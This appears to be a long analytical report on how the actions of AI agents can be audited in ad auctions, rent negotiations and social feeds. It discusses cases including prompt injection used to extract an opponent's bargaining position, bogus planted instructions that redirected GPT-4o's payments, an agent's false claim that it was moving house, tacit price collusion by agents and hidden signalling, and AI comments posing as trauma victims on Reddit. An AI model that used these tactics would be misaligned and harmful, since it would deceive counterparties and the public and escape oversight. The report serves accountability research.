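Whether an advertiser can check the price it was charged depends on the type of auction. Suppose a shoe company bids $4 and wins, and the next-highest bid is $3.50. In a first-price auction, it should pay $4, which it can check against its own log. In a second-price auction, it should pay $3.50, but the exchange could claim that a rival had bid $3.90 and keep the difference, and the shoe company couldn't tell.

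The economists Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't gain by breaking the rules in a way that no bidder would notice. They proved that, among sealed-bid auctions designed to maximise revenue, only the first-price auction is credible. Google's exchange switched to first-price auctions in 2019.

But the proof concerns an auctioneer who wants the most revenue from the current auction. An exchange that also owns a buying tool may prefer a particular bidder to win. The rival who bid $3.50 can't check that a $4 bid existed. Some exchanges tell losing bidders the lowest price that would have won, which helps, but the exchange itself supplies that number.

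Cryptography can close some of this gap. Each bidder would first send a commitment, a fingerprint of its bid combined with a random number, which fixes the bid without revealing it. After the auction, the exchange would publish a zero-knowledge proof that no committed bid was higher than the winner's, which a checker could verify without seeing the bids. If the exchange left out a bidder's commitment, that bidder would see that it was missing from the list of commitments.

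Producing such proofs for 55 million requests a second would take a great deal of computing power. An exchange could instead commit to every auction and prove a random sample later, when speed no longer matters. Even then, the proof wouldn't show whether a bidder was a genuine rival or one that the exchange secretly controls.

A cheaper test needs only a cooperative publisher. An auditor bids known amounts for ads on that publisher's pages, then uses records from both ends to compare what the advertiser paid with what the publisher received. This would expose a hidden fee on the test impressions, but an exchange that treats large customers differently might still pass the test.

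### When agents buy from agents

AI agents add a layer of decisions above the auction. Two sets of technical standards, both voluntary, describe how the agents would work.

A group of advertising companies launched the Ad Context Protocol in October 2025. A buyer's agent describes a campaign in ordinary language, and a seller's agent replies with available ad space and prices. The buyer's agent places an order, supplies the ads and later asks for a delivery report. The agents can agree on a price before an auction or without one. The messages between them are then the main evidence of how they reached that price. A delivery report with totals won't replace log-level data.

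In November 2025, IAB Tech Lab, the standards body that maintains OpenRTB, published for comment its Agentic RTB Framework, which deals with the auction itself. One company's agent runs on another company's servers, which saves the time of sending messages between them. The agent proposes a change to a bid request or a bid, such as adding an audience label, and states the purpose of the change. The host's software accepts or rejects it. These agents need to work in milliseconds, so most will be small specialised programs.

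A log of every proposal and the host's response would be excellent evidence, because it would include the changes that the host refused. But a voluntary standard can't force a company to keep that log for a year or show it to an outsider, so an advertiser has to require both in its contracts.

Some harms would not be visible in any one company's log, however complete. In simulations by the economists Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz, simple learning programs in first-price auctions often settled on low bids without being told to collude. This did not happen in second-price auctions. If real bidding agents did the same, each advertiser's log would show sensible-looking cheap purchases, and the publisher would lose money. An investigator would need several rivals' bids over time to see the pattern, and might still struggle to find a rule that anyone had broken.

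### What public ad repositories contain

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to publish a searchable repository of the ads they show. Each entry must include the ad, the advertiser, the payer, the dates the ad ran, the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached. Entries must stay up for a year after the ad last appeared. Platforms don't always comply, and X's repository was one of the issues in the European Commission's decision against the company.

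A repository can show that an agent ran a misleading ad or excluded a group of people from a job offer, but an entry doesn't show whether a person or an agent chose the audience. The repository has no bids, prices or losing advertisers, so an outsider couldn't use it to check whether the shoe company overpaid. Most newspapers' websites are too small for the duty to apply.

A separate EU law, the Digital Markets Act, requires the largest platforms to give advertisers, on request, free daily information on the price and fees for each ad and, if the publisher agrees, on what the publisher received. The requirement applies only to designated platforms and doesn't cover rival bids.

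### Scorecard for ad auctions

The scores are for a case where a US advertiser hires an auditor to examine display ads that its agent bought through an independent platform. The agent uses the marketing department's login, and the Google judgment has not taken effect.

| Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to record | 1 | Contracts usually call for billing records, but no general rule names the auction data to keep |
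| Record holder | 2 | The platform, exchanges and publishers write their own records, separately from the advertiser |
| Attribution | 0 | The platform's log shows an account that people and the agent share |
| Coverage | 1 | Purchases and prices are there, but losing bids are often gone and many impressions can't be matched or measured |
| Access and retention | 1 | The auditor depends on contracts with several companies, which may keep the rows only briefly |
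| Resistance to alteration | 0 | Each company can edit its own log, and the auditor often has no second log to compare |
| A rule to check against | 1 | Budgets and lists of blocked sites are easy to check, but exchanges keep much of their auction logic private |

The score of 2 for the record holder is somewhat uncertain because the companies that write these logs, though independent of the agent, earn fees from its purchases and may prefer not to document waste.

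An advertiser can improve several of the scores when it next negotiates a contract by asking for log-level data in a fixed format, retention for at least a year and a separate login for the agent. A newspaper's auditor has less bargaining power over Google but may soon have better data, because the per-ad file would raise coverage for the open-web ads that Google's server selects.

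## Private negotiations: records split between the parties

When two agents bargain by message, often only the two sides have records, and neither has to show them to an outsider. By contrast, several companies log each ad auction, though their logs are hard to join. Some firms already bargain by message this way. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Walmart began using Pactum's software in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one.

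### One rent negotiation and its records

Suppose a tenant tells her agent to find a flat for no more than $2,000 a month. A landlord's agent is advertising one at $2,100, and her agent offers $1,850. Nobody else has applied, but the landlord's agent replies that another applicant has offered $1,950 and will sign tonight. Her agent offers to match that if the landlord repaints the kitchen. The landlord's agent agrees, and adds that tenants who complain about repairs rarely get their leases renewed. The agents then sign a 12-month lease at $1,950.

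The signed lease survives, and each side's transcript may too. If the agents met on a rental website, the site may have its own copy of the messages. The landlord may also have private records, such as the agent's instructions and a list of applicants. The table shows whether an auditor could answer each question from one kind of record alone.

| Question | Signed lease | Either side's transcript | Website's copy | Landlord's private records |
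|---|---|---|---|---|
| What rent did they agree on? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the landlord's agent mention another applicant? | No | Yes, unless the other side disputes the text | Yes | Perhaps |
| Was there another applicant? | No | No | Only if every application goes through the site | Yes, if the list is complete |
| Did the landlord tell the agent to invent one? | No | No | No | Yes, if the landlord kept the instructions |
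| Was the remark about repairs a threat? | No | The wording is there, but its meaning is open to dispute | Same as the transcript | The instructions may help |

If the landlord kept no list of applicants, an auditor can't tell whether the agent broke a rule against false statements. Even proof that the agent lied wouldn't show how much the tenant lost. If the landlord would have accepted $1,850, the tenant is overpaying by $100 a month, or $1,200 over the lease. But the landlord's lowest acceptable rent may be recorded only in the agent's instructions.

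Suppose a landlord's AI agent promises a tenant that the kitchen will be repainted, and the promise is in both parties' transcripts but not in the lease. Many contracts include a clause that cancels any earlier promise left out of the contract, so an auditor might prove that the agent made the promise and still find that it doesn't bind the landlord.

New payment systems for agents improve the record of the result more than the record of the bargaining. Google's Agent Payment Protocol uses cryptographically signed "mandates" for agents' payments (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic Marketplace*). A mandate could help prove that the tenant authorized a deposit, but it wouldn't show why her agent settled on $1,950.

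### What transcripts revealed in experiments

A file of signed deals leaves out every failed negotiation, which can reverse an auditor's conclusion. Vaccaro and colleagues invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for bargaining agents, which all ran on OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model. The agents held more than 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy or a job. Another language model then rated the warmth of each set of instructions, meaning how friendly and sympathetic they told the agent to be.

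In the tenancy and job negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points. But they reached agreement more often, and they earned more when the researchers also counted the negotiations that failed. An auditor who had only the signed contracts might wrongly conclude that a warm agent was costing its client money.

The transcripts also showed how the entry that claimed the most value for itself got its good prices. It used prompt injection, which means putting text in a message that the other side's model treats as an instruction, to make opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever an opponent then offered worse terms than it had revealed, the agent asked "how am I supposed to do that?" From the final prices alone, it would have looked like a tough negotiator. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that the agent's author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation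 to large corporations, so similar methods may already be in commercial use.

A full transcript of the messages leaves out each agent's preparation. The overall winner's instructions required it to write a long analysis of its goals, limits and opponent before bargaining, and included safeguards to keep the analysis from the other side. An auditor trying to understand a concession would want to read that analysis, but only one party has it.

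The order of messages can matter as much as their contents. Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, question the businesses' agents and pay. The larger version had 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses. In a test of how agents chose between offers, every model favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market. In most cases, the models almost never chose the third.

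Message timestamps could suggest a simple explanation for an overpriced order, such as the agent paying before it compared the offers. An auditor who saw only the order might instead suspect that somebody had tampered with the agent.

Some of the evidence was outside the conversation. Bansal and colleagues planted false claims in businesses' descriptions, including fake Michelin listings, warnings of food poisoning at competitors and bogus system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was hardly affected, but the bogus instructions often led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the dishonest business. To find the cause, an auditor would need the description as it was when the agent read it, but a real business could have edited it since.

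The researchers could examine all this because one central server carried every message, but two companies that bargain by email have no such server. The models in both studies are also at least a year old, and newer ones may be harder to manipulate.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude, the company's model, what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained on Slack, a workplace chat system, without consulting anyone. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

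The transcripts contain mistakes that a list of prices would not show. One agent offered $3 for some ping-pong balls and revealed in the same message that it could spend anything under $5. Another claimed that its reply was late because it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person online. The claim was harmless and obviously false to anyone who knew that an agent had written it, but an invented rival applicant would be harder to recognise.

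Some losses weren't visible even in the transcripts. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs it randomly gave about half the participants a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. One participant's broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. On average, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Participants didn't notice the difference, rating Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06 on a seven-point fairness scale where the midpoint, 4, meant fair.

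An auditor who read the $38 negotiation might have found nothing wrong with it. Anthropic found the loss only because it had run the same market with a different model. An auditor could try a similar comparison by replaying a negotiation from saved instructions, though a real opponent might not respond the same way twice. Anthropic notes that Zhu, Sun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about model size in 2025. Anthropic's own result comes from volunteers trading small items with colleagues, so the gap may be larger or smaller in other markets.

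People who told their agents to bargain aggressively didn't get significantly better prices once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. Finding "negotiate hard" in an agent's instructions therefore doesn't prove that the instruction caused a bad deal. But Anthropic also cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people's instructions did affect how well their agents performed.

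### Why price coordination is hard to prove

The landlord's agent might have held out for $1,950 because similar flats nearby cost the same. Those rents might match because the landlords' costs all rose, because each landlord copied the others' advertised rents, or because the landlords agreed to keep rents up. An auditor with only the leases would see the same rents in each case. The difference matters because US law against price fixing requires an agreement, and copying a competitor's public price doesn't normally count as one.

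Pricing programs can keep prices high without any agreement, much as the simulated ad bidders kept their bids low. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which simple learning programs did this without communicating. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that agents built on language models could do the same. The agents set prices for competing firms over many rounds, using past prices and profits and the notes they had left for themselves. They quickly reached high prices, although nobody had told them to collude and they couldn't message each other. Harmless-looking changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

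The researchers also traced part of the effect to the agents avoiding price wars. An auditor could test for this with saved copies of the agents, by simulating a price cut by one firm and checking whether the others retaliate. The result might explain why prices stayed high, but it wouldn't prove that the firms had agreed to anything. The test also depends on each firm having kept the exact model, instructions and notes it used at the time.

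Agents can divide up markets as well as coordinate prices. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms with a memory of past rounds each specialised in some of a market's products, again without direct communication. Researchers have since studied markets where the competitors run on different models, as in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). Agents could also hide signals in ordinary-looking messages, so even a complete transcript can't rule out coordination.

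In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, alleging, as Courthouse News summarises it, that the software shared information between landlords to generate its recommendations. Investigators could follow private data from competing landlords to a common supplier. The complaint also quotes a landlord who said he liked the product because it used other subscribers' data to suggest rents, and who called this classic price fixing. Agents that only watch public prices would leave neither a trail of private data nor statements like these.

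The court never decided whether the evidence proved an unlawful agreement. RealPage settled in November 2025, without a trial, finding of fact or admission, according to the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025). The settlement bars the software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents, according to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). Under further terms listed in REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*, RealPage must stop surveying the market for such information, change features that limited price cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

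These terms are easier to audit than a general ban on collusion because a monitor can check which data enters the software without establishing what anyone intended.

The litigation has continued against the landlords and in the states:

- A judge has approved the federal settlement with RealPage. WSOC-TV reported at the time that North Carolina's own case was still active.
- Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units, settled with the federal government. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026) dates from 2 March.
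- LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million, and the court entered that judgment in June, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).
- On 6 July the government filed a proposed judgment against Willow Bridge, which the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains.

### When staff moved to unapproved apps

A duty to record doesn't help if the bargaining moves to an unrecorded channel. US financial firms must keep their staff's business messages, and they archive email and approved chat systems. But for years, staff at many firms also discussed business by text and on personal messaging apps. These conversations were missing from the record even when the resulting trades were recorded, like the requests for quotes that the Consolidated Audit Trail leaves out.

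In its fiscal 2024 enforcement results, the SEC (2024) reported that it had charged more than 100 firms and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties since December 2021. Over $600 million of that came from more than 70 firms in fiscal 2024. The SEC (2026) later put the total since fiscal 2022 at 95 actions and $2.3 billion. The SEC's *Twenty-Six Firms to Pay More Than $390 Million Combined* (2024) describes one round in which the firms admitted the facts and acknowledged violating the record-keeping rules.

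The SEC's present leaders argue that these cases identified no direct harm to investors and misused the agency's resources. Their argument has some force, since a fine for missing messages doesn't compensate anyone. But investigators can hardly identify harm in conversations they can't read. The SEC had earlier complained that the missing messages deprived it of evidence in its investigations, according to Patterson Belknap's *SEC Enforcement of Off-Channel Communications Continues*.

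A firm can keep an agent on recorded channels more easily than it can search its employees' phones, because an agent can use only the tools it has access to. The firm should still decide in advance what its agent does when the other side suggests moving to another channel, since an agent with a web browser may be able to open an account on another service by itself.

### Keeping a record without opening it

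There are good reasons not to record negotiations, or at least not to share the records. The tenant's messages might reveal her salary, an illness or the most she can pay, and a supplier's agent might reveal the supplier's costs. A central archive of such messages could also help competitors coordinate. If a rental website knew every landlord's lowest acceptable rent, it would hold the kind of private pricing data at issue in the RealPage case. So a database like the one for US share orders would be a poor model for rent negotiations.

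Sealed logs remove the need for a central archive. After each message, both agents would sign a digital fingerprint of the conversation so far and exchange signatures, while each side kept the text private. Neither side could then pass off an edited transcript as the original, though both could still delete their copies.

With escrow, a third party stores an encrypted copy of the messages. The decryption key could be split among the tenant, the landlord and the escrow company so that any two of them could open the file. The escrow company couldn't read it alone, and the landlord couldn't block access by refusing to cooperate. The landlord could separately deposit the agent's instructions and the list of applicants, under a contract that let the escrow company release them only to an arbitrator. That deposit would be more useful to the tenant, because she already has a copy of the messages.

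Disclosing messages only in a dispute would limit what the arbitrator reads. If each message had its own fingerprint in the sealed log, the tenant could reveal the message about the other applicant and prove it was part of the conversation without revealing the message about her salary.

But somebody has to start a dispute, and a tenant who believes there was another applicant has no reason to. If landlords coordinate, tenants may not even know that the relevant messages exist. A regulator would therefore need the power to open some sealed records without a complaint, perhaps a small random sample, which brings back part of the privacy problem. Escrow also costs money, which might be worth paying on a lease worth $23,400 in rent but probably not on a $38 bicycle.

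### Scorecard for private negotiations

The scores are for the tenant's lawyer, who wants to know whether the landlord's agent lied about another applicant. The agents bargained by email rather than through a website, and the landlord's agent used the leasing office's shared email address.

| Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to record | 0 | No general rule makes either side keep its messages before a dispute is in sight |
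| Record holder | 2 | The tenant has her own copy of the messages, separate from the landlord's |
| Attribution | 0 | The leasing office's staff and the agent write from the same address |
| Coverage | 1 | The emails are there, but the agent's instructions are not, and nobody can rule out a phone call |
| Access and retention | 1 | The lawyer has the tenant's emails but needs consent or a court order for the landlord's records |
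| Resistance to alteration | 1 | Comparing the two copies would expose an edit, but without signatures it may not be clear who made it |
| A rule to check against | 1 | The law restricts false statements in bargaining, but the emails can't show whether another applicant existed |

Before the bargaining starts, the tenant could improve her position by having her agent ask whether it is dealing with a person or a program and request written confirmation of any competing offer. The landlord might refuse, but the refusal would then be in both transcripts.

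Coverage could drop to 0 for a competition regulator investigating the whole street. If the landlords' agents had kept rents high by watching each other's advertisements, the regulator would find no messages between them.

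## Social feeds: complete records that outsiders cannot see

Anyone can read the posts on a social feed, unlike the messages in a private negotiation, but the evidence of who wrote a post and who saw it usually stays inside the platform.

In a hypothetical case, a football club wants a new stadium, and the city will hold a referendum on it. The club's public relations firm lets an AI agent run 20 accounts on a large social platform. With nobody reviewing its posts, the agent writes from one account, "I've lived here all my life, and my street needs these jobs."

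### Three records of one post

The public post is the record everyone can see. The platform's internal logs cover the account, the devices and network addresses behind it, how the ranking software treated the post and which users the post reached. The firm operating the agent may also have an agent-side log.

| Question | Public posts | Platform's logs | Operator's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the account say? | Yes, unless somebody has edited or deleted it | Yes, for as long as the platform keeps it | Yes |
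| Did an agent write it? | Rarely certain | Sometimes, from signs of automation | Yes |
| Do the 20 accounts belong together? | Sometimes, from wording and timing | Often, from shared devices or addresses | Yes |
| Who set the task? | No | Perhaps, from payment or login details | Yes, if the firm kept the instructions |
| Who saw the post? | No, only who replied or reacted | Yes | No |
| Did it change anyone's vote? | Only if a reader says so | No | No |

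A journalist with only the posts could suspect the accounts because they all joined in the same month and praise the stadium in similar words. But a residents' group that shares talking points would look much the same.

*Behind the Prompt* (2026) argues that a person could have privately instructed an agent to write any post it might write on its own. An observer who can't see the instructions can't tell the two cases apart, however closely they read the post. Timing occasionally helps. If an account responds to an event faster than a person could have typed an instruction, the agent probably acted alone, but most posts don't respond to events that can be timed so precisely.

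Public counts of votes and likes also leave out those the platform has removed as inauthentic. According to PPC Land, Reddit revokes nearly two million inauthentic votes a day and blocks 23 million views of spam. Outsiders must rely on the company to tell them how much it missed.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

People on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-generated comments there, without telling anyone on the forum, to test how persuasive language models are.

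*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft, describes software that picked suitable posts and assigned each to one of three methods. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, another model first read up to 100 of the poster's earlier contributions and guessed the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third, a model trained on successful past replies imitated the forum's style. For each post, the system produced 16 candidate replies, a model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes.

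The researchers say they read every comment before posting it, so these accounts were not strictly unwatched agents. Readers had no way of knowing about this review either. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes accounts that posed as a rape victim and as a worker at a domestic violence shelter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) found that 43 per cent of the surviving comments contained first-person claims to an identity, such as a profession or a traumatic experience.

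The surviving record is incomplete. The researchers operated 34 accounts, which The Decoder reports posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. The archive that Jaidka and Ahmed studied has 1,532 comments, about 250 fewer, from 33 accounts. It also doesn't label comments by model, although the researchers used several. An auditor would need the operator's log to find out whether one model invented more identities than another.

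Nobody outside the team uncovered the experiment. The researchers told the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the public on 26 April. The first comments therefore went undetected for about four months by the moderators and for over five by the people who had replied. If the researchers had stayed silent, the comments might never have been detected.

According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company did not know about the experiment until afterwards (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*), but he also said it had been able to detect "many of these fake accounts" (Engadget, *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*). A likely explanation is that Reddit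 caught many of the accounts as spam without realising that they belonged to one experiment. The researchers said Reddit's spam filters had eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, which means hiding an account's posts from others without telling its owner, according to a copy on Administrata of 404 Media's first report.

The public knew only which institution the researchers belonged to. The moderators knew the lead researcher's name but agreed to withhold it, and the university refused to identify the team. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers decided not to publish.

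In their prompt for profiling users, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had "provided informed consent". Nobody could have learned this from the comments or from Reddit's logs. It is public because the researchers, who operated the agents, published their prompts.

### Who was posting on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. An outsider has to ask whether its posts came from people, instead of the usual question of whether they came from bots.

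According to Fortune (2026), the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and write to Moltbook's main database. Moltbook claimed about 1.5 million agents, but the database listed only some 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. Gal Nagli of Wiz told CTech that anyone could create millions of agents with a simple loop, and that the site couldn't check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a script.

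Wiz could work out roughly how many owners there were because a flaw gave it access to Moltbook's internal records. The posts alone would not have revealed this. Wiz also confirmed that the flaw let it change live posts, which makes them less reliable as evidence. A post seen before Moltbook fixed the flaw might have been written by the named agent or its owner, or edited by a stranger.

Even a genuine agent post can be largely a person's work. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that Moltbook agents run on files in which owners set the agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules. It also found people bypassing the site's agent check to run spam campaigns. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) counted 6,384 posts by the busiest author in 15 days, about one every three and a half minutes around the clock. This rate suggests automation, but the study did not verify that the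 accounts were non-human.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) went furthest in separating autonomous posts from those influenced by people. It measured how regularly each agent posted, on the reasoning that an agent on a schedule posts at even intervals and human intervention disrupts them. The security breach that forced Moltbook offline on 31 January provided a check on this method. Agents had to log in again with their owners' help, and those that had posted regularly returned differently from those that had not. The study traced the much-discussed posts about AI consciousness to agents with clear signs of human involvement.

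This evidence is useful for groups of accounts but weaker for any single post, because a person can schedule posts at even intervals and an agent can wait a random time before posting, as the Zurich accounts did.

### How reliably can anyone detect agent accounts?

Detectors are now very good at recognising AI-written text of a reasonable length. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97 per cent of the entirely AI-generated texts. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people, or 0.01 per cent.

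The documents averaged 751 words, whereas the median Zurich comment had 226, and many posts are far shorter. Detection is also harder when a person supplies the ideas and a model writes them up, which is how a public relations firm would probably use an agent. The leading commercial models recognised AI prose in 77 to 81 per cent of a smaller sample of such texts, though some had received only a light AI edit.

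The models flagged 0.5 to 5 per cent of the recent news articles that Pangram, a commercial detector, had classed as human-written. Some of the flagged articles may have been AI-written. But small differences in the error rate matter a great deal on a large platform. Suppose agents write 10,000 of a million comments and a detector catches 97 per cent of them, or 9,700.

| Share of human comments wrongly flagged | People wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged comment is an agent's |
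|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 99 | 99 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent | 4,950 | 66 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 49,500 | 16 per cent |

Older detectors can also miss text from whole families of models. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) scored 223,775 Reddit comments with Fast-DetectGPT, a standard tool, and notes that the tool could reliably detect only GPT-4o's text in comments.

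Recognising the text doesn't identify the operator. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the company behind 98 per cent of stories and articles generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the stadium posts, that would identify the supplier of the model but not the club. Claude Fable 5.2 named the username behind 69 per cent of comments by very active Reddit users, while Opus 5.5 identified none of the accounts that were new to a forum. The method is therefore better at identifying ordinary people who post a lot than at tracing a new account set up for a campaign.

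Other detectors judge the whole account. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) combines an account's profile, text and behaviour. One of its measures is how much the sequence of the account's actions can be compressed, because repetitive sequences shrink more. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that published scores for bot detectors are often inflated because the tests compare bots with randomly chosen users. A fairer test would compare them with people who post as often as bots do. The review also warns that detectors often fail when the bots change, and that a system that learns from its own mistaken flags could silence legitimate minority voices.

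By the researchers' count, Reddit's filters eventually caught 62 per cent of the accounts in the Zurich case. This is a rough field result, and nobody has said how many real people the same filters hid.

### Asking for the logs under EU law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data from very large platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The first covers public data, such as posts and their visible reactions, and is open to non-profit groups as well as universities. The second lets "vetted" researchers ask for internal data. The European Commission set out the procedure for the second route in a delegated act, a detailed regulation under the main law. It adopted the act in July 2025, and the act took effect on 29 October that year.

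A university team that wanted to investigate the stadium accounts would go through four steps:

1. The team applies through an online portal to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. It has to show that it is independent of commercial interests, disclose its funding, explain how it will protect the data, and say why it needs each item.
2. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to send the platform a formal request. It has 80 working days. For many of the largest platforms that country is Ireland.
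3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets. The coordinator then has another 15 days to decide.
4. The team gets access for a fixed period, often in a secure system that it can't copy data out of.

The full process could take about five months, by which time the city would have voted and the platform might have deleted some of the logs. But the process could provide a wide range of data. The delegated act's examples include what individual users saw and how they reacted, which the public posts don't show.

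The research must concern a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as a threat to elections or public health. A local referendum might qualify, but a resident who suspects she argued with a machine can't apply on that basis alone. Smaller platforms are exempt, and Reddit was not on the Commission's list during the Zurich experiment.

None of the Reddit and Moltbook studies described here used vetted access, so they can't show how well it works for finding agents. The older route to public data has had mixed results. In February 2025 Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit in Berlin, won an urgent court order for X's public data on the coming German election, but X had not handed over the data by the time the election was held. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made their procedures for requesting public data so burdensome that researchers often received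 partial or unreliable data.

### The decision against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the Digital Services Act. Two of the three breaches affect anyone trying to audit agent accounts, while the third concerned X's ad repository.

X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for example by scraping (copying web pages in bulk with software). The Commission found that X's application process also put unnecessary obstacles in their way. It found the blue checkmark deceptive too, because anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account. An auditor therefore could not treat the checkmark as evidence that a person had written a post.

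The Commission gave X 60 working days to say how it would deal with the checkmarks and 90 to submit a plan for the other breaches. In January 2026 the Commission opened a new investigation into X's chatbot, Grok, and extended an existing one to cover the platform's recommendation system. X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February. The original proceedings had begun in December 2023, so the Commission took two years to go from a formal investigation to a ruling on data that was already public.

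### What American researchers lost

American researchers once had better tools than this, but those tools depended on the companies' goodwill. Twitter ended free access to its data interface in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. Reddit restricted its own interface that year and cut off Pushshift, an archive that many academic studies relied on. Meta closed CrowdTangle, which tracked how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024.

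Meta's replacement, the Content Library, has more data in some respects, but researchers must apply for it and most news organisations don't qualify. No federal law gives researchers a right like the one in Article 40. Scraping is also legally risky. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had studied hate speech on the site. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, but the group had to defend itself for months.

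A US prosecutor or a party to a lawsuit can demand a platform's logs, but they need a case first, and the evidence for one may be in the logs. The EU's route is slow, but it lets someone examine the logs before anyone is sued or prosecuted.

### Why full logs would not settle the harm

If the city's investigators obtained all three records, they would learn that the club's agent ran the 20 accounts and that 200,000 people saw the posts, but not whether the posts affected the vote.

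If the posts changed one vote in 500 among those people, that would be 400 votes, enough to decide a close referendum. To detect an effect that small reliably, a researcher would have to compare nearly a million people who saw the posts with nearly a million similar people who didn't, but only 200,000 people saw them. No voter could point to a loss either, unlike the tenant who overpaid for her flat.

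Deltas gave the r/changemyview experiment an unusually good measure, but the results depend on what is counted. The draft reports success rates of 9 to 18 per cent, against 3 per cent for people, but it covers only 478 of the 1,061 posts that the accounts had answered by then, because the researchers excluded posts that were later deleted. Across the whole experiment, the accounts earned 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8 per cent. A delta also doesn't show whether a change of view lasted.

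Finding a rule that the agent broke is also difficult because an auditor can't check posts one at a time. Platforms' bans on fake or coordinated accounts apply to the pattern behind the posts. "My street needs these jobs" is a lawful opinion, and it would be unremarkable from a resident. Here the writer is an agent posing as a resident, and it also writes for 19 other accounts.

Rules about disclosure are easier to apply, but have gaps. The r/changemyview forum prohibited undisclosed AI comments, so all the Zurich comments broke a written rule. The researchers admitted this, but argued that they had not technically run bots because a person reviewed and posted each comment. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires disclosure of AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, but similarly exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial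 responsibility. California prohibits using a bot to influence a vote while hiding that it is a bot, but only if the user intends to mislead.

### Scorecard for social feeds

The scores are for university researchers investigating accounts like the stadium ones on a very large platform. The first column is for researchers with vetted access in the EU, and the second is for those with only the public posts, which is usually all a US team has.

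| Question | EU, vetted | Posts only | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to record | 1 | 0 | EU platforms must keep documents supporting their risk assessments, but no rule names the log entries; the US has no general rule |
| Record holder | 2 | 2 | The platform writes its records separately from the agent's operator |
| Attribution | 0 | 0 | Logs may link accounts to a device, but people and agents can share both |
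| Coverage | 1 | 0 | The logs can include reach and deleted posts, but not the agent's instructions; public posts have none of these |
| Access and retention | 1 | 0 | Vetted access takes months, and entries may be gone by then; other outsiders can't see the logs |
| Resistance to alteration | 0 | 0 | The platform can change its records, and outsiders can prove it only for posts that somebody saved |
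| A rule to check against | 1 | 1 | Written rules exist, but most turn on who was behind the account or what they intended |

The record holder's score would fall to 1 if the platform ran the agent itself.

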